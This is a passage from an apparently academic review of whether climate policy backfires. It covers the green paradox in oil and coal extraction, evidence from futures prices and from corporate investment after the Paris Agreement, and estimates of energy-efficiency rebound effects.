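Nobody can observe the Saudi government's discount rate. Kellogg chose 3 percent after inflation because Saudi Arabia can borrow at about one percentage point more than the United States. He had better evidence for private companies, where most estimates are between 7 and 10 percent after inflation. He also used the private rate for the second group, because many of those governments have poor credit and depend heavily on oil, which makes it risky to wait. This agrees with Sinn's view that insecure owners extract quickly. But such owners have little scarcity rent for climate policy to destroy, so they have less reason to respond by extracting even faster.

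### Separating anticipation from falling demand

Kellogg isolates the effect of anticipation by running his model three times from 2023 onwards. In the baseline, demand grows slightly until 2030 and then stays level. In the foreseen decline, demand shrinks over 75 years until nobody wants oil at any price, and producers know this from the start. In the unforeseen decline, demand shrinks in the same way, but producers always believe it will shrink no further. Demand is identical in the two declines, so any difference in extraction between them comes from what producers expected.

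| | Baseline | Unforeseen decline | Foreseen decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total extracted, billion barrels | 1,624 | 1,244 | 1,185 |
| Present value of extraction at 3%, billion barrels | 798 | 665 | 648 |

The foreseen decline reduces total extraction by 27.1 percent compared with the baseline. Most of this reduction would happen even if producers did not foresee the decline. Compared with an unforeseen decline, anticipation reduces total extraction by 4.8 percent and its present value by 2.7 percent, so any shift toward earlier extraction is too small to offset the lower total.

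Kellogg reports that drilling falls immediately, with an initial 2.0 percent drop in investment before demand changes. A weak green paradox would require an increase.

Responses differ widely between producers. Core OPEC extracts more when it foresees the decline, partly because it has a large scarcity rent to lose and partly because other producers cut back. Shale producers hardly respond, because their wells run down too quickly for demand in fifteen years to matter and they have little scarcity rent. Conventional producers in the other two groups account for almost all the disinvestment. Their response outweighs core OPEC's because they produce about 70 percent of the world's oil in the model.

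When Kellogg removes the need to invest, so that producers can vary output freely, anticipation raises total extraction by 2.3 percent. Only the green paradox effect then remains, and it is still small. When he also sets every producer's discount rate at 3 percent, scarcity rents rise to between $21 and $25 a barrel for all four groups, and anticipation raises total extraction by 11.0 percent. This version is closest to the standard green paradox model, but a foreseen decline in demand still leaves total extraction 25 percent lower than in the baseline.

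Kellogg leaves out some features of the industry that would probably strengthen disinvestment. These include exploration and offshore platforms, which take years to pay off, and the rising cost of reaching the remaining oil. But he also assumes producers have full foresight, and he doesn't estimate how uncertainty about demand would affect the result.

### Investors in coal plants

Users of fossil fuel can also disinvest. A coal-fired power plant can run for forty years, so an investor who expects strict climate policy in ten years has reason not to build one. *Disinvestment Prevails Over the Green Paradox When Anticipating Strong Future Climate Policies* (Bauer, McGlade and colleagues, 2018) used two models of the world's energy system to compare this response with early extraction by fuel owners. In the models, investors began to withdraw from coal plants about ten years before the policy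 started. Some owners sold fuel sooner, but the effect was small. Overall, emissions were 5 to 20 percent lower before the policy took effect.

This effect is larger than the one Kellogg finds for oil, plausibly because coal is so abundant that its owners earn little scarcity rent and so have little to gain by selling early. Even if they cut their prices, there would be fewer new plants to burn the coal.

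The result depends on investors expecting strong policy. A promise to subsidise solar power would deter them only if they thought it would leave the plant with fewer customers or a lower price for its electricity. Existing plants may also respond differently from new ones. Kellogg cites work by Andrew McKinley, who argues that an owner who expects a rule to shut a plant has a reason to run it harder in the meantime.

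### What would bring the green paradox back

Kellogg repeated his calculation with many different assumptions. The middle column below gives the effect of anticipation alone, and the last column compares the foreseen decline in demand with no decline.

| Assumption | Effect of anticipation on total extraction | Foreseen decline compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | −4.8% | −27.1% |
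| Every well declines by 30% a year | −1.4% | −30.2% |
| All producers discount at 9% | −6.8% | −28.4% |
| All producers discount at 3% | +3.5% | −22.2% |
| Reserves of 2,602 billion barrels | −7.9% | −55.4% |
| Reserves of 1,283 billion barrels | +4.6% | −5.5% |
| Demand disappears in 50 years | −8.5% | −50.5% |
| Demand disappears in 100 years | +0.1% | −5.8% |
| Decline starts after 5 years | −3.5% | −22.1% |
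| 15% of demand remains for ever | −1.0% | −2.4% |

Kellogg concludes that a large green paradox requires investments that pay off very quickly and high scarcity rents everywhere, and that neither is likely. This holds for the 11 percent result, but the direction of the effect is less certain than its size. Either lower discount rates or smaller reserves alone are enough to make anticipation raise extraction. When every producer uses the same discount rate, the effect changes direction at a rate between 3 and 4 percent.

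Both assumptions are doubtful. Private companies would have to discount at less than half the rate most estimates suggest. The figure of 1,283 billion barrels excludes undiscovered oil, and official American and international estimates of proven reserves are higher than Kellogg's main figure of 1,624 billion. Disinvestment is therefore the more likely outcome worldwide, but a modest green paradox is still possible.

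A delay before demand starts to fall can produce a weak green paradox even in the main version of the model. If demand does not start to fall for five years, wells that companies drill today will have produced much of their oil before the decline begins. Drilling then increases at first and the oil price falls, but disinvestment later reduces the total. When all producers discount at 9 percent, this early increase disappears. The price at the start of year five is then $84.50 a barrel, compared with $83.18 in the baseline, because producers have already cut back.

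The OPEC cartel could also break down. Its members hold back output today to protect high prices later, and they would have less reason to cooperate if they expected the market to disappear. When Kellogg assumes that core OPEC starts to compete as soon as it foresees the decline, anticipation still reduces total extraction by 2.3 percent. But producers extract more of the oil early, so the present value of extraction is 0.7 percent higher than with an unforeseen decline.

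None of these changes makes the fall in demand itself counterproductive. In all 24 versions of the model, a foreseen decline reduces both total extraction and its present value compared with the baseline. If each barrel does the same harm no matter when someone burns it, and governments discount that harm at 3 percent, none of the versions produces a strong green paradox.

However, Kellogg's main version assumes that nobody will want oil at any price after 75 years. Cheaper clean energy might not eliminate demand without a binding limit. Owners of cheap oil could cut their prices sharply, and some buyers would probably still want it, especially for aircraft and chemicals. When Kellogg leaves 15 percent of demand in place permanently, producers extract nearly all their oil, only 2.4 percent less than in the baseline. But they take hundreds of years, so the present value of extraction is still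 17.3 percent lower. As Sinn feared, clean technology hardly reduces total emissions in this case, but it delays most of them instead of bringing them forward.

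## Evidence from oil and coal markets on early extraction

Kellogg's results depend on discount rates and oil reserves that nobody can observe directly. Market data offer a separate check. News that makes climate policy more likely should lower today's oil price if the green paradox is stronger, and raise it if disinvestment is stronger, because companies would drill fewer wells.

Both predictions are hard to test because nobody records what owners expect. Traders often know whether a bill will pass long before the vote, so the price may already have moved. A researcher who compared prices just before and just after the vote would then find no change, even if the law had a large effect. Oil also gets cheaper for reasons unrelated to climate policy, such as a recession or a new discovery. Cheap oil may also help a climate bill pass, if opposition is weaker when fuel costs less.

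### Betting odds on a climate bill

Norman and Schlenker, in a draft dated December 2024, use betting odds to measure expectations about the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American emissions and cut them 83 percent by 2050 but stalled in the Senate. On Intrade, a betting exchange, people could buy a contract that paid a dollar if the United States set up a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010, so a price of 40 cents implied a 40 percent chance. The odds ranged from 0 to 57 percent and peaked when the House passed the bill.

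They compare the daily change in these odds with the same-day change in the price of oil futures over 420 trading days between May 2009 and December 2010. A futures contract fixes a price now for oil delivered in a later month, and they use contracts for each of the next 24 months. They also allow for changes in American share prices, because good economic news tends to raise both share and oil prices.

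They estimate that if the odds had gone from 0 to 100 percent, oil futures would have fallen by 3.44 percent. The odds usually moved by only a few points at a time, and even a 10-point rise would have lowered the price of an $80 barrel by about 27 cents, which is easily lost among ordinary daily movements. The estimate is therefore imprecise. It is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a fall of about 7 percent.

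The estimated effect is larger on days when the odds moved a lot:

| Days included | Number of days | Effect of odds going from 0 to 100% | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 420 | −3.44% | 1.87 |
| Odds moved by at least 1 point | 118 | −3.71% | 1.97 |
| At least 3 points | 56 | −3.89% | 2.26 |
| At least 4 points | 38 | −6.83% | 2.07 |
| At least 5 points | 26 | −7.08% | 2.39 |

The last two estimates are clearly significant, but they rely on very few days of data for how oil prices normally respond to share prices. When Norman and Schlenker use all 420 days to estimate that response, the estimate for the 26 days with the largest moves shrinks to −4.01 percent. An effect of 3 to 4 percent is therefore easier to defend than one of 7 percent.

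The pattern across delivery dates supports Norman and Schlenker's interpretation. Most news about oil, such as a storm or a cold winter, affects near-term prices more than distant ones. While the bill was under discussion, a 1 percent change in the current oil price typically came with a 0.90 percent change in the one-month contract and a 0.58 percent change in the 24-month contract. News about the bill, however, affected later contracts somewhat more than earlier ones. Their explanation is that new wells take time to drill, so extra supply arrives gradually. A temporary disturbance could not easily produce this pattern, although other lasting changes in the oil market could.

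American commercial oil stocks also moved in the expected direction, falling by an estimated 4.75 percent for a rise in the odds from 0 to 100 percent. Storing oil is profitable only if the price is likely to rise by enough to cover the cost of storage, so when long-term prices fall by more than near-term ones, people who hold oil have a reason to sell it. If the price had fallen because people wanted less oil at the time, stocks would have risen as unsold oil accumulated.

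This makes a drop in current demand an unlikely explanation, but traders would also run down their stocks if they expected demand to weaken in a year or two for some other reason. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level and comes from 85 weeks of data. Stored oil has already been extracted, so falling stocks and prices suggest earlier sales but don't show that producers pumped more oil.

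### From a lower price to higher oil use

Norman and Schlenker multiply the 3.44 percent price fall by a demand elasticity of −0.6 and conclude that passing the bill would have raised world oil use by 2 percent in that year, before its limits took effect. The abstract of their National Bureau of Economic Research version gives a range of 2 to 4 percent, roughly what the smallest and largest estimates in the table would imply.

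This estimate uses a long-run elasticity, which includes changes that take people years to make, such as buying a different car. The same paper uses a short-run elasticity of −0.26 for a different calculation. Applying that to the 3.44 percent fall would imply a rise in oil use of about 0.9 percent, which is probably a better guide to the first year.

The bill never passed, but traders thought it might, so the debate alone could have lowered prices for a while. Norman and Schlenker estimate that the lower prices added 8 to 10 million tonnes to oil consumption over the whole period, or about one day of world use.

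Even the 2 percent figure would establish only a weak green paradox. The futures prices cover two years, while the bill's limits would have tightened over four decades, so the prices can't show whether owners would eventually have left more oil in the ground. They also don't contradict Kellogg's finding that disinvestment usually prevails, because his model produces a temporary fall in the oil price when demand starts to decline only after a delay.

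### Other explanations for the price changes

Cheap oil might have raised the bill's odds of passing, rather than higher odds lowering the oil price. Norman and Schlenker reply that the largest changes in the odds followed political negotiations scheduled well in advance, which are unlikely to have coincided with daily movements in the oil price. They also compare each day's oil price with the next day's odds and find no significant relationship.

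Traders may instead have expected the bill to slow the economy, which would reduce demand for many raw materials. Copper should then have fallen too, since its price responds to share prices as strongly as oil's does. The estimated effect on copper is a statistically insignificant fall of 1.59 percent, but this estimate is so uncertain that copper could have fallen by as much as oil. Aluminium, which is also sensitive to the economy, shows a small and insignificant rise, which is somewhat better evidence against this explanation.

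The quality of the betting odds is a bigger concern. On days when the contract traded, the median volume was only 12. On 12 May 2009 the odds rose by 20 points, between two days on which they fell by 10. On 15 March 2010 they rose by 12 points, and the news item Norman and Schlenker list for that day is about a report on carbon capture. A handful of bettors may have caused some of these changes. When Norman and Schlenker keep only the 107 days with at least the median volume, the estimated effect is similar, at −4.09 percent, but no longer statistically significant.

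Random errors in the odds would normally make the effect look smaller than it is, so they are not a reason to dismiss it. Errors in the dates could matter more, because the relationship disappears when Norman and Schlenker pair oil prices with the next day's odds. Two economists, Kyle Meng and Derek Lemoine, supplied copies of the odds whose dates differ by one day, and Norman and Schlenker use Meng's dates.

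Lemoine and other researchers have questioned whether prediction markets reliably reflect the wider market's beliefs. His 2017 study instead looked at one event, Senator Lindsey Graham's decision in April 2010 to abandon the Senate's climate bill. Albuquerque, Kruttli and colleagues (2024) report in *Financing and the Green Paradox* that he found coal futures prices and coal storage both rose after talks on the bill broke down. The green paradox predicts this response when a threat to future demand disappears.

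The increase in storage also suggests an explanation that does not involve scarcity rent. If power companies or traders hold larger stockpiles because they expect coal to stay valuable, they push up its price without any mine owner changing long-term plans. The reverse could explain the fall in oil prices and stocks when the Waxman-Markey bill looked likely to pass. Storage can shift fuel use by months, which matters much less for the climate than a lasting increase in extraction.

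Relying on a single event also creates timing problems. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding in the Gulf of Mexico that same week and could have affected energy prices. The betting odds had already fallen by 5 points on the Saturday and another 5 on the Sunday before Graham's announcement on Monday 26 April. In their own test on coal, which uses all the days in their sample, Norman and Schlenker find a statistically insignificant price fall of 1.02 percent. They suggest that air pollution rules already restricted the future use of coal in the United States, so the climate bill would have made less difference to coal owners.

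### Court cases and acid rain

Norman and Schlenker also examine two court cases, which don't require betting odds. In June 2015 a Dutch court ordered its government to cut emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Few lawyers had expected the environmental group Urgenda, which brought the case, to win. After allowing for share prices, oil futures fell by 0.5 to 0.9 percent that day, depending on the comparison years used.

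The other case concerned whether the US Environmental Protection Agency had to regulate carbon dioxide from cars. Many people expected the result by the time the Supreme Court ruled in April 2007. Norman and Schlenker therefore use 6 December 2006 as the event date, when newspapers reported that Justice Anthony Kennedy, who held the deciding vote, seemed to favour the states suing the agency. Oil futures fell by about 0.5 percent.

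Both falls were reported as statistically significant. But oil prices often move by more than 1 percent in a day, and with only one day for each case, it's impossible to rule out other causes. For the Dutch result to match the estimate for the Waxman-Markey bill, traders would have had to conclude that the ruling raised the chance of comparable restrictions elsewhere by 12 to 20 percentage points, which is a lot for a ruling in a small country. These two days add little to the evidence from the betting odds.

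An older test comes from the Acid Rain Program, which Congress passed in 1990 to limit sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations starting in 1995. High-sulphur coal would become less attractive once the limit applied, so its owners had several years to sell it first. Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf found in 2014 that the price of high-sulphur coal fell after the law passed, according to Norman and Schlenker. The price fall fits the theory, but the theory also requires that power stations burned more of this coal before the limit applied. Comparing prices before and after one law also can't fully separate its effect from other changes in the coal market.

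### What oil companies did after the Paris Agreement

Investment data show more directly how companies respond. In December 2015, 195 parties adopted the Paris Agreement, a climate treaty that made stricter policies seem more likely. Researchers who compared companies' spending before and after the agreement disagree about whether it raised or lowered that spending.

The timing makes this comparison difficult. Oil prices fell by around half after 2014, partly because American shale producers were extracting so much oil. Companies also cut their investment sharply. Researchers have to separate the effect of climate policy from a collapse that would have happened anyway.

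Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, find that climate policy reduced investment by 6.5 percent between 2015 and 2019. Their sample includes up to 117 listed oil and gas companies, which account for about 40 percent of world oil production. They measure each company's exposure to climate policy by how often phrases such as "carbon tax" come up when its managers discuss results with financial analysts on earnings calls.

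An oil or gas company invests about 3 percent less when its exposure is one standard deviation higher. For the same difference in exposure, companies outside the energy industry invest 4.9 percent more, perhaps because they see opportunities in the switch to clean energy. Bogmans and colleagues obtain the 6.5 percent figure by applying the oil and gas estimate to the change in each company's exposure between 2015 and 2019. A simpler comparison with companies outside the energy industry gives a 22.6 percent fall in investment after the Paris Agreement. Bogmans and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because the shale boom also lowered expectations of future oil prices.

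In the European Central Bank working paper *Burn now or never?*, Adolfsen, Heissel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They study 103 fossil fuel companies from 2010 to 2021, split into two groups by how often climate change came up in their earnings calls before the Paris Agreement. After the agreement, the companies that had discussed climate change more often invested 30 to 40 percent more, relative to the other group. The difference came from spending on fossil fuel exploration, and the researchers found no sign of a shift into renewables.

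The increase was only relative, since both groups cut their investment. In the simplest version of the comparison, the less exposed companies cut annual investment by about 54 percent relative to their existing plant and equipment, and the more exposed ones by about 36 percent. Adolfsen and colleagues attribute the general fall to cheaper oil and the smaller cut among more exposed companies to the green paradox.

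### Why the two studies disagree

Adolfsen and colleagues argue that companies outside the energy industry make a poor comparison group, since cheap oil helps an airline or a factory but hurts an oil producer. This objection is strong against the 22.6 percent estimate but weaker against the 6.5 percent one, which lets the average investment of oil and gas companies vary separately from year to year and so accounts for oil prices that affect all of them alike.

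More importantly, the two studies answer different questions. Bogmans and colleagues mostly compare companies with one another, and find that those whose calls include more discussion of climate policy invest less relative to their size. They do not control for every permanent difference between companies. A cautious company with older fields might invest little and also attract many questions about climate policy, without one causing the other. Adolfsen and colleagues remove permanent differences and examine which companies' investment changed most after Paris. Exposed companies could invest less than others throughout and still make smaller cuts after 2015. Bogmans and colleagues find that the effect of exposure did not grow stronger after Paris.

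The two papers also define exposure differently. Bogmans and colleagues use only the part of the measure that concerns regulation. Adolfsen and colleagues also include talk of physical damage and new business opportunities, because regulation hardly came up in many companies' calls before the Paris Agreement. Their exposed group therefore probably includes companies that were interested in climate change but didn't feel especially threatened by policy.

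The companies in this group are also much larger, with average assets of $75 billion against $13 billion, and their share prices are less sensitive to the oil price. Large companies may have coped better when oil became cheap. Adolfsen and colleagues check for this by allowing companies of different sizes to follow different paths each year, and the effect shrinks only slightly. It also remains after they allow for sensitivity to oil prices. These checks make size a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out other differences between a global oil company and a small driller.

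Albuquerque and colleagues add a third interpretation in a draft dated December 2025. They study American companies in many industries and measure exposure by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue, using facility reports. After Paris, annual investment at companies with above-median emissions fell by 1.1 percentage points of total assets compared with other companies, a large change given that the average company in the sample invests 6.9 percent of its assets a year.

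They argue that polluting companies brought investment forward before the Paris Agreement because they feared higher borrowing costs. Suppose a company can borrow at 5 percent today but expects lenders to charge 8 percent if a climate law passes. It can save money by starting a new factory now. This effect could occur with a cement works as well as an oil field, because the company doesn't need to own a finite deposit. But the effect depends on borrowing costs rising only if the law passes. If lenders will charge polluters more whether or not it passes, a greater chance of regulation makes early investment less attractive, because the factory is less likely to be worth finishing.

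But disinvestment would also produce lower investment after Paris. Bogmans and colleagues take a fall in investment as evidence against the green paradox because they treat Paris as a warning of regulation still to come, whereas Albuquerque and colleagues take a fall as evidence for the green paradox because they treat Paris as the event that companies had been preparing for.

| | Bogmans and colleagues | Adolfsen and colleagues | Albuquerque and colleagues |
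|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Listed oil and gas producers worldwide | Large listed fossil fuel companies worldwide | American companies in many industries |
| Exposure | Talk of climate regulation | Talk of climate change in general, before Paris | Emissions per dollar of revenue |
| Comparison group | Companies outside energy, and less exposed oil and gas companies | Less exposed fossil fuel companies | Companies with lower emissions |
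| Result | Exposed companies invest less | Exposed companies cut less after Paris | Exposed companies invest less after Paris |
| Interpretation | Disinvestment | Green paradox | Investment brought forward to before Paris |

Albuquerque and colleagues support their interpretation by noting that the polluting companies' emissions rose relative to those of other companies after Paris, as they would if new factories had just opened. They also cite the Waxman-Markey bill, which offered free permits to manufacturers that used a lot of energy. Manufacturers just below the threshold, which would have had to pay for permits, increased their investment in the first quarter of 2010. But the bill's chances were starting to decline in that quarter, so some of these companies may have invested because they thought it was less likely to pass. The sequence is clearer in Ryan Merrill's 2018 study of American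 oil and gas companies, which Norman and Schlenker cite. He found that companies sped up spending on wells when climate bills came out of committee in Congress.

Total investment is an imperfect measure of early extraction. A company that expects oil demand to fall might drill more shale wells, which pay off quickly, and cancel an offshore platform that would take decades to pay off. Its total spending could fall even as it extracted more oil in the next few years.

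The samples also leave out most of the owners with the strongest reason to sell early. Only two of the 117 oil and gas companies in Bogmans and colleagues' sample are in the Middle East and North Africa. In Kellogg's simulations, Saudi Arabia and its neighbours respond to falling demand by extracting more, while private producers cut back. A fall in investment among listed companies is consistent with these simulations, but we can't infer from it what the Saudi government would do.

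### Expected regulation and cheaper technology

Most of these tests concern regulation that companies or traders expected. The Waxman-Markey bill and the Acid Rain Program both set limits on emissions, and the Dutch court ordered a reduction. Technology-first policy does neither, so the estimated 2 percent rise in oil use can't simply be applied to a subsidy for batteries or a research grant. Owners might respond less to a subsidy, because nobody knows whether it will produce a substitute cheap enough to take their customers. They might respond more to research, the worst case in Sinn's analysis, because it doesn't reduce their sales today.

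Norman and Schlenker provide some evidence on this difference. They compare monthly oil prices with how often ten American newspapers covered international climate negotiations and renewable energy policy. When coverage of negotiations was one standard deviation higher, oil futures fell by about 0.8 percent. Coverage of renewable policy had no significant effect. Kellogg cites an earlier draft as finding that oil prices rose with news about renewable policy, which would be the reverse of a green paradox. The estimate in the December 2024 draft is still slightly positive, at 0.2 to 0.3 percent, but it is too imprecise to support that conclusion.

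The estimate is also too imprecise to show that renewable policy has no effect. The data are compatible with anything from a price fall of over 2 percent to a rise of almost 3 percent, a range that easily includes the effect of climate negotiations. Norman and Schlenker suggest that two responses may cancel out. The threat of a cheaper substitute should lower the oil price today. But governments have often supported renewables instead of limiting emissions, so oil owners may also take the news as a sign that no limit is coming, which would raise the price.

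The newspaper measure counts articles without recording whether they describe stronger or weaker policy. For example, coverage of renewable policy peaked when American companies accused China of selling solar panels below cost, a dispute that could have led to tariffs and more expensive panels. Most of the articles also concern wind and solar power, which threaten oil owners less than electric cars do.

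Biofuels compete directly with oil. In 2014, Quentin Grafton and his co-authors tested the effect of American biofuel subsidies and, according to Norman and Schlenker, found that higher biofuel production led to higher oil production. Of these studies, this is the closest to a test of technology-first policy, and it supports the green paradox. But the researchers used yearly changes in biofuel production as a proxy for changes in subsidies, and production of both fuels can rise for the same reason. When drivers want more fuel, its price rises, farmers and oil companies both produce more, and governments may find it easier to subsidise biofuels. Biofuels were also already on sale, so the result can't show how oil owners respond to research on a future substitute.

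## How energy efficiency can raise energy use

Energy buyers can also undo part of what a new technology saves. Unlike fuel owners, they don't have to predict anything. They only have to respond when heating or driving gets cheaper. Economists measure the loss as

rebound = 1 − (actual energy saving ÷ potential energy saving)

The potential saving is what an engineer would calculate by assuming that nobody changes their behaviour. Backfire is a rebound above 100 percent. Rebound is negative if energy use falls by more than the potential saving.

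Jevons thought backfire was normal, and his best-known example was Scottish iron. Ironmakers cut the coal needed per tonne of iron to less than a third, yet their total coal use grew tenfold between 1830 and 1863, so output must have grown more than thirtyfold. He thought the saving caused the growth, because lower fuel costs made iron cheaper and ironmaking more profitable, which attracted new customers and furnaces, and much of the iron went into engines and railways that burned coal themselves.

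But this is another before-and-after comparison. Britain was building railways in those years and would have wanted far more iron in any case.

### A car that uses a fifth less fuel

Suppose a driver covers 10,000 km a year in a car that uses 10 litres of petrol per 100 km, and petrol costs $1.50 a litre. She uses 1,000 litres a year and spends $1,500. A new engine cuts fuel use to 8 litres per 100 km at no extra cost, so the potential saving is 200 litres a year.

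Each kilometre now costs 12 cents in fuel instead of 15. If the elasticity of driving with respect to this cost is −0.2, the 20 percent fall leads her to drive about 4 percent further, or 400 km. The extra driving uses 32 litres, so she saves 168 litres instead of 200. This increased use of the improved device is called the direct rebound, and here it cancels 16 percent of the expected saving.

She also has $252 left over. Whatever she buys with it takes energy to make or use, which adds an indirect rebound. The energy figures below are rough illustrations, in litres of petrol.

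| What she buys with the $252 | Energy per dollar, litres | Extra energy, litres | Total rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| Books and films | 0.05 | 13 | 22% |
| An average mix of goods | 0.10 | 25 | 29% |
| A flight | 0.40 | 101 | 66% |
| More petrol | 0.67 | 168 | 100% |

Spending the money can cause backfire in this example only if she buys something that uses more energy per dollar than petrol, and most goods use far less. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) reports that recent studies mostly put the indirect rebound at 5 to 15 percent. The economist Karen Turner has argued that it could even be negative, because refineries and power stations use a lot of energy and need less of it when customers buy less fuel.

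For small efficiency improvements, researchers can treat the elasticity, without its minus sign, as the direct rebound, so −0.2 means 20 percent. For larger improvements, this slightly overstates the rebound because people also drive the extra kilometres in the more efficient car, which is why the example gives 16 percent instead of 20.

### Lower energy prices and faster growth

One driver's saving has no effect on the price of oil. If millions of drivers use less, the price falls and other people buy more. The share of the saving lost in this way depends on how strongly buyers and producers respond to price:

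price effect = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

Suppose efficient cars would reduce oil use by 100 barrels if the price of oil stayed the same. The drop in demand lowers the price, so other buyers use more. With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1.0, both in absolute value, other buyers use about 29 of those barrels and producers cut output by the other 71. With a demand elasticity of 0.6 and a supply elasticity of 0.2, other buyers use 75. Gillingham and his co-authors think that producers respond strongly to price in the long run and that other buyers probably offset 20 to 30 percent of the savings in the oil market.

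The price effect can't cause backfire by itself, because the price stays low only if total demand is lower than it was. The rebound from this effect could still reach 100 percent in the fixed-stock model of oil, where another driver later burns whatever one driver saves. Rising extraction costs and reduced drilling by oil companies both weaken the effect. Turner expects such disinvestment to make the rebound smaller in the long run than in the short run. If suppliers can produce more or less energy at the same cost per unit, as Derek Lemoine assumes in a 2020 model, lower demand doesn't reduce the price at all.

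Efficiency could in principle cause backfire by speeding up economic growth, the channel closest to Jevons's argument. Efficiency makes energy-intensive industries more profitable, so they expand. Inventions can also spread to other industries, and lighter materials developed for aircraft may end up in cars. In a recession, money saved on fuel and spent elsewhere may put idle workers and machines to use.

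Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, sets out a simple model by Harry Saunders that shows what the growth channel depends on. The economy produces one good from energy, labour and capital, and the price of energy is constant. In the short run, before firms add new equipment,

rebound = elasticity of substitution ÷ (1 − energy's share of costs)

The elasticity of substitution here measures how readily firms replace labour and capital with energy when energy becomes cheaper to use. If energy makes up 10 percent of costs, the formula gives these results:

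| Elasticity of substitution | Short-run rebound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 28% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 100% |
| 1.0 | 111% |

If the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is zero, firms need a fixed amount of useful energy for each unit of output, so they keep the whole energy saving. An elasticity of 1, a standard textbook assumption, guarantees backfire regardless of the data. Firms expand further when they have time to invest. If the elasticity is 0.7 and labour makes up 60 percent of costs, this expansion raises the rebound from 78 to 83 percent.

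Stern cites research that puts the elasticity between 0.6 and 1. Lemoine's multi-industry model uses estimates with a median of 0.25 and produces a rebound of 38 percent when efficiency improves across the whole American economy. The rebound is 80 percent if only energy companies become more efficient, because their improvement lowers the price of energy for everyone. Lemoine also shows that the rebound depends on how readily consumers switch between products. If more efficient smelting makes aluminium cheaper, energy use depends partly on how many people then choose aluminium over wood.

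### What drivers and households do

For driving and household electricity, the better studies mostly imply a direct rebound of 5 to 25 percent, and Gillingham and his co-authors give 5 to 40 percent as the general range. They selected studies that follow the same people or places over time or use experiments. In the last column below, each elasticity is used as the rebound.

| Place and years | What people use | Elasticity | Implied direct rebound |
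|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1997–2001 | Driving | −0.045 | 5% |
| Canada, 1990–2004 | Driving | −0.08 | 8% |
| California, 2001–2009 | Driving, new cars | −0.23 | 23% |
| Germany, 1997–2009 | Driving | −0.46 | 46% |
| California, 1999–2007 | Household electricity | −0.09 | 9% |
| Illinois, 2003–2004 | Household electricity | −0.10 | 10% |
| Connecticut, 2011 | Household electricity | −0.12 | 12% |

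Germans may respond more than Americans because better public transport makes it easier for them to leave the car at home, and higher petrol prices give them more reason to. Estimates for poorer countries most often lie between −0.10 and −0.40, though most of those studies rely on weak data.

All the estimates in the table measure short- or medium-run responses. Over decades, people can also move further from work or buy a second car, so the long-run rebound is probably larger. Economists have few reliable measurements of it.

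Another reason for caution is that most of these studies measure how people respond to energy prices, and people may respond differently to an efficient machine. In earlier work, Gillingham found that drivers respond less to better fuel economy than to cheaper petrol, perhaps because they see the pump price every time they fill up. Others have found an equal or larger response to fuel economy, which would make sense if people expect an efficient engine to last longer than a low petrol price. Comparing owners of efficient cars with other drivers can also mislead, since someone with a long commute has more reason to buy an efficient car. An electricity elasticity covers everything in the house, but a family that turns down its air conditioner when the price rises may not change its habits after buying a more efficient fridge.

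Home heating matters more for the climate than laundry, but the evidence on it is thinner and older. Stern reports a 2015 study of British households by Mona Chitnis and Steve Sorrell that covers gas, which heats most British homes. They estimated a rebound of 41 percent for gas, 48 percent for electricity and 78 percent for vehicle fuel, counting both the direct rebound and the emissions from whatever people buy with the money saved. Petrol taxes probably help explain the high figure for vehicles, because a driver who saves a litre saves a lot of money and can spend it on goods that carry less tax and cause more emissions per pound spent.

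A more efficient machine may also differ from the old one in other ways. Lucas Davis studied American households that received efficient washing machines in a field trial and found an elasticity of only −0.06. The new machines were larger and gentler on clothes, and people put more into each load. The Mexican government gave households cash and cheap loans to replace old appliances. Davis, Alan Fuchs and Paul Gertler found that electricity use fell by just 7 percent after a household replaced its fridge, and rose after it replaced its air conditioner. The rise is household-level backfire, but better efficiency was only one possible cause. The new fridges may have been bigger and the air conditioners quieter, and the families had also received money.

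### Models of whole economies

Most researchers use computable general equilibrium models to include prices and growth. These models are systems of equations that describe how every industry, household and government in an economy buys and sells. Researchers run the model with and without more efficient energy use and compare the results.

Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 21 studies of this kind and found an average rebound of 58 percent and a median of 55 percent. In 12 other studies that used different methods, they found an average of 71 percent. They conclude that rebound may remove more than half of the expected energy savings.

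The average of 71 percent is less reliable than it looks. One of the 12 studies, by Morakinyo Adetutu and co-authors, covers 55 countries and finds a rebound of 90 percent in the short run and −36 percent in the long run. The individual results average 71 percent only if the short-run figure is used. With the long-run figure, the average would be about 60 percent. Another study averages 150 percent across 40 countries and regions, but its results range from −2,716 percent for Brazil to 636 percent for Indonesia, which Brockway and his co-authors themselves call implausible. Excluding that study as well would lower the average to about 52 percent. Four of the remaining studies probably underestimate the rebound, because they treat the fall in energy use per dollar of GDP as the improvement in efficiency. As Stern points out, that ratio already reflects most of the rebound.

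The rebound estimates from equilibrium models are closer to each other than the models' assumptions justify. A model of Italy gives a rebound of 21 percent in its main version, but between 5 and 210 percent under different assumptions. The elasticity of substitution has a particularly large effect, as it does in Saunders's formula, and the values these models use for it often have little connection with measured ones.

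The estimated rebound also depends on assumptions about workers. In a model of the United Kingdom, the rebound for electricity is 21 percent if the number of workers is fixed and 47 percent if higher wages attract more people into work, because the economy can then grow more.

Trade can cause backfire in one region without causing it worldwide. Models give a rebound of more than 130 percent for Scotland, but about 30 percent for the United Kingdom as a whole. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so when Scottish industry becomes more efficient, Scotland generates more electricity for export, and some of this replaces production elsewhere. A model of German industry also gives a smaller rebound for the world than for Germany, because German factories take business from foreign competitors, which then use less energy.

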